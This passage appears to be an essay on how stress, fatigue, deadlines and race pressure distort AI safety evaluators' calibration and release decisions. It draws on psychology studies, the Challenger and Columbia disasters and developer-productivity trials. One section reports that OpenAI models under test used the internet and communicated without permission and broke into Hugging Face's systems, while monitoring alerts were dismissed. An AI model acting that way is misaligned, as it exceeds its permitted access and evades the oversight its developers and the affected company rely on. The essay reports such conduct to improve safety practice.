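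A team can also feel threatened by something other than the model. The speech changed how people responded to news about burglary, even though the two were unrelated. If a threat makes people more receptive to bad news of every kind, a team worried about a rival may pay more attention to both an alarming test result and a rumour that the rival is ahead. The test result would be a reason to delay the release, but the rumour might seem a reason to hurry.

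### Running out of time

A deadline can make work worse even if everybody stays calm, but hurried people may still recognize their errors well if they get a moment to reflect. In experiments that Pleskac and Busemeyer published in 2010, people compared the lengths of lines or the populations of cities, sometimes with instructions to be quick. Hurrying made their choices less accurate, but they then spent longer rating their confidence, and those ratings separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings they gave after unhurried choices. The choices took seconds, so a safety team can't assume that the same thing happens after a hurried week. Still, a team could easily wait an hour after finishing its findings before rating its confidence in them.

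Stress and a deadline together may be worse than either alone. In Doroc's experiment, people used the full 40 seconds on more than a third of the problems, and their accuracy on those was about 12 percentage points lower than on the rest. Some of that gap is due to difficulty rather than the time limit, since people run out of time on the problems they find hardest. But stress was also linked to a larger fall in accuracy on those problems. An increase of one standard deviation in the cortisol response went with a fall of 4.5 points when people ran out of time, compared with 0.7 points when they finished early, a fall small enough that it could easily be chance.

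The extra mistakes were mostly wrong "no" answers. Stressed people who ran out of time became more likely to say that no combination of items would reach the target. That helped when no such combination existed, but when one did, their accuracy was 25 points lower than on similar problems they finished in time, and not far above guessing.

An evaluator faces the same kind of question when asked whether a model can break into a company's network. The correct answer is "yes" if any combination of prompts, tools and attempts would work, and "no" only if none would. Doroc and colleagues call the shift towards "no" pessimistic because their volunteers were giving up on finding a solution. In a safety test, however, "no" is the reassuring answer, and a stressed evaluator who runs out of time might report that the model lacks the ability without having finished the search.

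The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it still needs to be replicated. The volunteers also didn't rate their confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether they realised how weak their last-second answers were. Even so, a test report can easily record whether the team finished its planned search or ran out of time, and the person deciding on the release can then give an unfinished search less weight.

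### Stress that lasts for months

All the stress experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, but a release sprint can last weeks, and one sprint may follow another. A person's reaction to a hostile panel may be a poor guide to how they judge evidence after three months of worrying about layoffs.

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* covers a situation closer to lasting stress. It compared 65 people who estimated their risks of misfortune during the pandemic with 58 who did so outside it. The preference for good news faded during the pandemic, as it had under threat in Garrett's study, but this time because people made less use of good news. That could be a problem for a safety team, which also needs to accept evidence that a model is harmless. But stress was not the only thing that changed during the pandemic. People also heard risk statistics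 every day, and those tested then placed more trust in the averages they were shown.

Smith and colleagues looked for lasting effects of severe stress. They gave an online version of their memory test to 36 people who had intrusive memories of a stressful or traumatic event, and to 44 people with no history of mental illness. The groups did not differ clearly in average confidence or self-monitoring. This is mildly encouraging about the lasting effects of severe stress, but it may not apply to an employee in the middle of a long sprint, who is still under pressure.

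Doroc and colleagues note that acute stress affects people differently depending on how much chronic stress they are already under. To avoid this variation in their results, they excluded anyone who was going through a stressful period or working night shifts. The same rule would probably have excluded much of an AI company's staff in the weeks before a release. After months of strain, an evaluator might react less to each new alarm because they are used to alarms, or more because they are worn out, and an experiment on students who weren't already stressed can't show which.

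## Deadlines, races and talk of emergency

A rested and calm team can still make a bad release decision if everyone believes time is short. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. The experimenters had told some students they had a few minutes to spare, some to go straight over, and others they were already late. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of the late group.

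The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but a single remark about the time seems to have made a large difference. Darley and Batson thought some of the hurried students didn't realize the man needed help, while others did but felt the experimenter was depending on them. In the terms used for release decisions, hurry would have changed some students' beliefs about the risk and given others a stronger reason not to stop.

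In the same way, talk of urgency can lead people to describe delay as more harmful, so that "we can't let the date slip" becomes an argument for release.

Pressure can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a safeguard doesn't work. Even a well-calibrated team would keep the model in testing if someone had to show that the safeguard works before release, but would release it if someone had to show that the safeguard is broken to justify a delay.

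### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in detail on a telephone conference the evening before the launch.

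Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, first recommended against the launch. Its engineers didn't want to fly with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest flight so far, and they expected about 29°F (−2°C) in the morning. Gas had got past the first ring on that flight, but also on one at 75°F, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, found the argument about temperature unconvincing. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

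Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. The most senior of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The engineers still objected, but the managers decided without them and recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

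The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They had mostly discussed past flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Somebody could have made this comparison with one more day, although it is much easier to see which comparison to make after the accident.

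The commission's analysis of human factors found that certain key managers had slept less than two hours the night before. They had been on duty since one in the morning for a launch attempt that NASA then called off, and had been working for almost 20 hours when the conference began. The commission treated their lack of sleep as a possible influence on the decision, not an established cause, and wrote that excessive hours raise "serious questions" when critical management decisions are at stake.

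The evidence of fatigue was clearer in an incident three weeks before the Challenger launch. Operators who were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift accidentally drained about 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from another shuttle's fuel tank, and the countdown stopped 31 seconds before launch. Sleep loss is known to cause this kind of slip at a console. The Challenger decision is harder to attribute to fatigue, because managers who demand proof of danger will overrule an engineer who lacks it even when they are well rested.

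### How a warning sign becomes normal

Everyone at the conference had already heard about O-ring damage. The design allowed for none, but engineers had found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later flights. In 1985 Marshall made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for six flights in a row.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the records of these earlier decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found the same sequence repeatedly. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and officially acknowledged that the risk had gone up. They then reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable. Each decision to accept the damage helped justify accepting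 slightly more the next time.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, gave an example of how this changed people's reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring would fail only if the cut was a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood what was happening.

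By Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was acceptable. She disagreed with the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. If she's right, asking people whether they are cutting corners won't reveal the problem, because they will honestly say no.

An uneventful flight, like a harmless release, is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a team thinks an anomaly is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% risk of disaster per flight, so its overall estimate of the risk is 5.5%. After five uneventful flights, it should think the lower figure about 62% likely, which lowers its estimate to about 4.4%. A company with a limit of 2% should have stopped before the first flight and should still stop before the sixth. Even this small reduction is justified only if the anomaly stays the same, but the O-ring damage was getting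 worse.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam fell from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, again killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the tank was not supposed to shed any debris, but that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with pictures. A large piece had struck a booster only two flights before. NASA had assigned somebody to investigate but had let the next shuttle fly before the work was due.

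NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date in seconds. Treating the earlier foam strike as a serious anomaly could have delayed several flights. According to the board, the deadline may well have subtly influenced how managers handled both strikes. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but much like Boisjoly, they had to prove there was a danger before anyone would request them.

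Vaughan advised the Columbia board, so its similar conclusion is not fully independent support for her theory. Both inquiries also began with a disaster. Many shuttles that NASA launched under schedule pressure came back safely, and nobody examined the decisions behind those flights as closely. The two cases show how a deadline can contribute to a fatal decision, but not how often it does.

NASA's staff at least had written standards to compare with what they were seeing. An AI evaluator who finds that a model has deleted a file may have no rule for how many such deletions are acceptable, which makes it harder for the team to notice that it has started to accept more.

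### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and published accounts describe what they did about them.

- Months before the breach, two employees emailed executives to say that the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Reporters from The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried their story.
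- In late May, an internal team noticed models communicating and using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the faults it knew about and let the evaluations resume.
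- On July 19, another alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion itself.

The employees who wrote the emails were worried about monitoring in general, and the published accounts don't suggest they predicted this breach. But the reply they received matters because it answered a question about risk with a release date. The executives may have had other reasons for thinking the monitoring was good enough, but the reported exchange doesn't include any.

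The July 5 decision had a different problem, which was that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. Similarly, the Rogers Commission found that the NASA officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch didn't know that Thiokol had at first advised against it.

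OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. In its technical report, quoted by Axios, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it wrote that they "should have". "Should" admits a mistake, while "could" is compatible with staff having made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

The company has since shifted the burden of proof. When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, it now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An on-call engineer who is still unsure after half an hour therefore has to stop the run. Somebody still has to judge which alerts count as severe.

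OpenAI disputes that it brushed concerns aside. According to Yang Liang's summary of the Times story for the Chinese site DoNews (2026), a spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, critics whom OpenAI fired, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff could raise concerns and disagree openly until the firings. They fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so. The three have a stake in the matter, but their description of the earlier culture is favorable to the company, so it is probably sincere. It is also compatible with the story about the emails, because staff can be free to object to the schedule and still be overruled every time.

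David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he then wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson knew the process well, but an essay about a company's culture can't establish why particular people made a particular decision on June 27.

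The published accounts also do not show whether anyone was tired. All three dates fell on a weekend, and July 5 was the Sunday after Independence Day. This is weak evidence that the crew was small or exhausted, because the staff who began stopping the runs on July 19 were also working on a Sunday. To judge whether fatigue played a part, an investigator would need to know who was on call, how long they had been awake and how likely they thought a serious problem was. The Decoder reports that METR, one of the groups that examined the models' behaviour, lists staff interviews among the things that a thorough independent investigation would need.

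### Why each company thinks it can't slow down

In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo and told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT. Built In, a technology trade site, describes this as putting speed before safety. The memo shows that OpenAI treated a rival's success as an emergency, but not that anyone shortened a safety test. Establishing that would require comparing the tests planned before the memo with those completed after it.

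A race can make hurrying reasonable for each company even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose each company values slowing down together at 3, racing together at 2, racing while its rival slows at 4, and slowing alone at 1. Racing gives a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race, and each gets 2 instead of 3.

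People in such a race may understand their situation accurately, in which case better calibration won't get them out of it. But they could also be wrong about the payoffs. A company that expects a disaster to ruin whoever causes it might do better by slowing down even if its competitors don't, and then it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. People who have worked for years on the assumption that stopping would leave them worse off may not have checked recently whether that is true.

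On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement warns that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

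Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Like people who want to go faster, the signatories believe that time is short, but they draw the opposite conclusion because they see the main danger in speed rather than delay.

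A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them (nearly a quarter) anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224 signatories, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid publicity. Signing was hardly an act of defiance, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

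This makes the statement good evidence that many insiders, including senior ones, think progress could become too fast for them to keep it safe. It is weaker evidence about their own working conditions, because someone can worry about the speed of the whole industry and still think their own team had enough time for its last evaluation. The signers also chose to sign, so we can't tell from their number what the rest of the staff think.

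### When an emergency justifies giving up sleep

Many people who work on AI safety believe that the situation really is an emergency, and some of them give up sleep, exercise or friendships because of it. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argues that this makes sense less often than people suppose. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Skipping sleep, leisure or exercise increases what a person can do now by reducing what they can do later.
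2. This is worthwhile only if the need will pass before the cost arrives. Missing a night's sleep can help with a problem that has to be solved in five hours, but not with one that will take a year.
3. People who don't know how to solve a problem should protect their general abilities, such as noticing new things and learning, because they can't tell which ones they will need.
4. AI risk may last for years, and nobody has an accurate map of how to reduce it.
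5. People working on it should therefore mostly keep to something like a normal life.

People are most likely to dispute the fourth step. In 2022 Salamon thought the most dangerous period might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty. Someone who now expects AI to automate its own research very soon could say that the emergency has become a short one. But Salamon relied more on the lack of a map than on the timescale, and people would still lack a map if the deadline were shorter.

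The argument still allows for some late nights. An engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning and knows how to stop the run should get up and stop it, because the emergency is short. Finding out why a model's answers get worse on exam-like questions is different, because the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for and most needs to be alert for that kind of work. Release sprints may each last only a few weeks, but they recur often. Someone who wrote reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, as Robinson did, would have faced one every three or four months.

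One reviewer of the essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because they leave no hard choices. When there is a fire, people put it out, and they don't have to weigh other concerns or take responsibility for neglecting them. The reviewer also noted that anyone who can convince others that their issue is an emergency gets a lot of help quickly, so people will hear about more emergencies than there are. This is one person's introspection, but it suggests a reason for a team to be suspicious when a deadline happens to settle a difficult argument.

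### Does trying very hard distort judgment?

Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on exhaustion:

1. People trying to improve the long-term future are very unsure whether they are doing good or harm.
2. They therefore need sound judgment above all, in order to notice if they are doing harm.
3. Trying very hard makes people bend the evidence to suit their goal and leaves them less room to question it.
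4. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

There are many examples of the first step in safety work. A weak evaluation can create a false sense of security, and a badly written law can make things worse. Schmied also notes that people worried about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which then sped up AI development.

A simple calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. Assume that a person's work does equal amounts of good or harm, depending on whether they have chosen the right direction. Its expected value is then

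*effort × (chance of helping − chance of harming)*

Suppose each unit of effort counts as +1 if it helps and −1 if it does harm. Someone with a 90% chance of helping then averages 0.8 per unit, and someone with a 60% chance averages 0.2. If both work 50% more, the first person achieves more overall unless the extra effort lowers their chance of helping by more than about 13 percentage points. For the second person, a drop of just over three points cancels the gain. A slight loss of judgment can therefore cancel out a lot of extra work when the person wasn't sure of the direction to begin with.

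The argument then depends on whether trying hard causes such a loss, and Schmied cites no study showing that it does. A footnote to the main claim reads only "This is well-known in psychology", and Schmied then admits that Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the sentence.

Some research supports a version of the claim. In *Effects of Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets on Illusion of Control* (1989), Gollwitzer and Kinney had some students weigh up a personal decision they had not yet made and others plan how to carry out one they had already made. The students then pressed a button that had no influence on whether a light came on. When the light came on often, the students who had been planning thought they had more control over it than the others did.

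In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) offered some people money for finishing a task quickly. The reward led them to predict that they would finish sooner than they did, and to pay less attention to how long similar tasks had taken before. An evaluation team with a bonus tied to a launch date might likewise underestimate how long its tests will take.

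These experiments tested commitment to a plan and a reward for speed, not how hard people were trying. An evaluator can also try very hard to find out whether they are wrong. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda reviewed evidence that people motivated to be accurate often reason more carefully, and that people who want a particular conclusion accept it only if they can find some justification. So the third step seems to be true of trying hard to reach a fixed result, such as a release on Monday, but not of trying hard in general.

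Schmied also suggests a deeper reason, that the brain treats beliefs and desires as the same kind of expectation, which makes them hard to tell apart. Several readers rejected this. One replied that beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't, and that nobody can get a roast duck into their mouth by believing it is there. Another accepted that the two are related but thought them easy to distinguish. A more sympathetic reader warned that trying harder to be objective may introduce the same distortion, because people then become invested in seeing themselves as objective. The objections weaken the speculation about the brain, but the rest of Schmied's argument doesn't depend on it.

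### If the deadline is real

Both arguments face the objection that delay can also harm people. A model that finds security flaws could let hospitals fix them before criminals use them, and every week of extra testing leaves the hospitals exposed. A safety researcher who takes the weekend off may finish a method for detecting dangerous behaviour a month after a company needed it. People who refuse to hurry in such cases are still responsible for the effects of the delay, even though haste is bad for judgment.

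Salamon accepts sacrifices in a short emergency with a known remedy. Schmied claims only that people should try less hard when other things are equal, and allows that the reasons for trying harder may be stronger. Neither gives a way to decide how much distorted judgment to accept in order to save a week, and no experiment has measured this trade-off for this kind of work.

A team can still ask what the deadline is based on. If somebody can name the date, the people who would be harmed by missing it and roughly how much, the team can weigh that harm against the risk of release. For the hospitals, giving the model to their security staff first might prevent most of the harm without a public launch. If the only answer is that a rival will get ahead, the team should ask how far ahead and what difference a two-week lead has made before. Companies have plenty of past launches they can check.

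## Whether expertise protects against overconfidence

In most of the experiments on sleep loss, stimulants and stress, volunteers did a simple task they had never done before. An AI evaluator may have years of practice at a much harder one. Practice often makes people more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily teach them how accurate they are. People in some professions judge their own accuracy far better than people in others.

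### Weather forecasters

People who forecast rain are among the best-calibrated experts on record. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews forecasts that the US Weather Bureau made between April 1967 and March 1968. Over more than 16,800 forecasts for the hours just ahead, the stated chance of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of three percentage points. For the periods furthest ahead, the average difference was five points.

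Knowing about weather isn't enough to make forecasters well calibrated. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City attached probabilities to 1,095 forecasts, and the probabilities were too high over most of the scale. The forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought later forecasters did better because they had more experience with probabilities and because their forecasts were part of their ordinary work, not an experiment.

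Skill at judging one's own uncertainty can be narrow. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked four forecasters in Denver, with an average of 26 years' experience, to predict high and low temperatures. Two chose one range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the temperature and another that they thought had a 75% chance. The temperature fell inside these ranges 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. The other two were given ranges 5°F and 9°F wide and had to estimate the chance that each would contain the temperature. Their estimates averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time.

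Only two people used each method, so the difference may have come from the people rather than the methods. But even the first pair did worse when they forecast 24 hours ahead instead of 12. Their 50% ranges contained the temperature only 39% of the time, because the forecasters had hardly widened them to allow for the extra uncertainty. There were only a few dozen of these forecasts, so some of the drop could be luck. Still, an evaluator who is well calibrated about a test next week could easily be overconfident when making predictions about next year's model.

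### Doctors and political experts

Doctors can be far less well calibrated than this. In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases online and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If 6.4 means 64%, they were overconfident by about 58 percentage points on the harder cases. The more confident doctors also asked for fewer extra tests, which gave them less chance to discover a mistake.

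These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident doctors are in daily practice. The experiment had only two hard cases, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that perfect calibration is impossible on questions that mislead most people. The rain forecasters, by contrast, made predictions for easy and hard days alike.

However, an older experiment with many more cases found a similar pattern. In 1962, Oskamp gave students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients and asked whether each patient was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall, the students most, but they were slightly underconfident on the easy profiles, with 83% confidence and 87% accuracy. As with the doctors, confidence changed much less than accuracy when the cases got harder.

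This could matter a great deal under pressure, because exhaustion makes an ordinary case harder to judge. If people's confidence responds as weakly to exhaustion as it does to a difficult case, they will end up overconfident, like the team in crunch month A. The sleep-loss experiments give some reason to doubt that it responds so weakly, because tired volunteers did rate themselves lower. They knew they had been awake all night, whereas a doctor may have no sign that a case is hard.

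The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that these experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't. Tetlock remarked, according to the same review, that the experts did little better than a dart-throwing chimp.

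*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses some of the same data, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The two percentages support this, because events the experts called a "sure thing" happened nearly five times as often as events they gave little or no chance. Random guesses would show no such difference. The experts had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they were overconfident, since their "sure things" happened only 73% of the time.

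### What feedback does

A rain forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained, hardly anyone disputes the answer, and the same question comes up hundreds of times a year. A doctor may never hear that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to another doctor. A political expert may wait five years for an outcome and then argue that it nearly went the other way.

These professions differ in other ways too, so experiments are better evidence that feedback is the reason. In a 1958 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five sessions, 14 of them saw how their stated confidence compared with their results. The average gap between the two shrank by 48%, while it grew by 36% among six people who didn't get this information. In *The effects of feedback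 and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal also found that showing people their calibration record improved their calibration.

Learning the result of each judgment may not be enough to make people more accurate. In another experiment, people who heard the outcome after every judgment became less prone to forecast too high, but their forecasts also became more erratic, and their overall error didn't clearly improve. They may have overreacted to the latest result. An evaluator who has just missed something serious could do the same, so a summary of the past 50 findings is probably a better guide than the latest finding alone.

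Calibration may also carry over to new kinds of question. Adams and Adams gave eight people feedback for four days while they judged coloured dots, general statements and weights. On the fifth day, these people were better calibrated on word pairs than eight others who had received no feedback. The study was tiny, and all its questions had quick, certain answers.

### Which safety judgments get feedback

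Safety judgments differ widely in how soon anyone learns whether they were right.

| Judgment | When the answer comes | How a mistake can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A longer test will give the same result | Days or weeks | Nobody runs the longer test |
| A strange log entry came from a faulty test | Days | Nobody looks at the entry again |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Months, if at all | Nobody finds the prompt that reveals it |
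| The release is safe enough | Years, if at all | Nobody traces the harm to the model |

The first judgment is most like a rain forecast, and an evaluator could become well calibrated on it. For the judgments least like a rain forecast, people can disagree about the answer even after something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face breach differed on whether early signals "could" or "should" have led to a faster response.

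Feedback on log entries is also lopsided. If an evaluator raises an alarm, colleagues investigate and soon find out whether it was justified. If the evaluator dismisses an entry, usually nobody checks it again. Suppose the evaluator is 95% confident in each dismissal but right only 85% of the time, and colleagues recheck ten of them. There is a 54% chance that they will find at most one mistake, which would seem consistent with 95% accuracy. The evaluator could gain years of experience this way without becoming better calibrated.

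A senior evaluator's years in the job are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust them when they say they are 90% confident. It would be more useful to know how many similar claims they have made and later seen confirmed or overturned.

### Experienced developers and AI tools

Programmers get quick feedback on much of their work because they can see whether the code runs. They can still be wrong about what helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers did 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools on it.

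The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, although they could earn money for accuracy. The 54 machine learning experts predicted a 38% reduction, and the 34 economists predicted 39%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts what the developers believed. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had some general skill at telling long tasks from short ones.

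The developers were probably misled because they never got feedback on the difference AI made. They saw how long each task took, but not how long the same task would have taken the other way. A safety team faces a similar problem when it estimates how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the answer depends on what that person could do without the model. An expert's impression after a week of using the model may be as misleading as the developers' was, and a trial that compares people with and without the model is much better evidence.

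The developers estimated time but didn't say how sure they were, so the trial doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense. But it shows that experienced people can use a tool for months and still misjudge its effect on their own work.

### What has changed since the trial

The slowdown is out of date for current AI tools. METR (2026) reported a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most.

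*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where the developers had expected a substantial benefit, compared with 6% overall. This suggests the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

It's less clear whether people still overestimate the benefit. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them about three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Nobody measured their actual productivity. Seven of them claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of the seven, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

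METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the view that they knew about the earlier trial and had corrected themselves, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected. If METR's preferred explanation is right, people can learn from others' feedback as well as their own. Either way, the survey is a reason to be cautious when a company treats its employees' impressions as evidence about a model, as Anthropic has in its staff surveys.

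### How well AI experts predict AI

AI experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), machine learning experts surveyed in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay.

The same year, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some of them experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters" with good forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated scores on three AI benchmarks, and that the superforecasters were further off.

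Experts may learn from surprising results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a series of forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. In the first, forecasters had thought the actual score on a mathematics benchmark very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters were still predicting too little progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different groups of experts, but the results of the 2022 tournament fit the first better.

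Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The respondents may not all have been AI experts. Still, the size of the hacking error suggests that it is risky for a team to plan its safeguards around the score it expects the next model to get.

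A team couldn't fix this by raising all its estimates, because the machine learning experts in METR's first trial made the opposite mistake and expected far too much from AI. They were predicting how much AI would help people with real work, while the tournament participants were predicting test scores. A safety team has to judge both, so it would need to keep a separate record for each.

### Experts under pressure

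Very few studies have combined experts, real pressure and a measure of confidence. The nurses who underestimated themselves after a night shift and the student pilots on modafinil judged their reaction times, which are only a small part of their jobs. The firefighters in Colorado were on duty, but they estimated their own risk of misfortunes such as burglary. A better test would give the same doctors equally hard cases before and after a night shift and ask how sure they were of each diagnosis, but published examples are hard to find.

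Researchers may cope better than the volunteers did on familiar tasks, because these take less effort. An experienced evaluator might check a routine log accurately on a night when a novice couldn't. That advantage would be smallest on a new model that behaves in unfamiliar ways, where the evaluator has also had the least feedback.

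## Recording forecasts before the results are known

AI evaluators rarely get the quick, regular feedback that helps rain forecasters judge their own accuracy. A company can create some by having its evaluators write **pre-registered forecasts**, which are dated probabilities for precisely defined outcomes, recorded before anyone knows the results. Once the outcome is defined, an entry takes a few minutes. The company can also write down in advance how it will respond to each result, which is easier to do before an inconvenient result arrives.

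### Writing an entry

1. **Define the outcome.** Two people who disagree about the model should still be able to agree on whether the outcome happened. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague. "The model takes control of the main server within 48 hours" is clear enough.
2. **Name who will settle it and when.** This should be someone who made no forecast and isn't responsible for the release date. Without a closing date, nobody can ever say that the answer was no.
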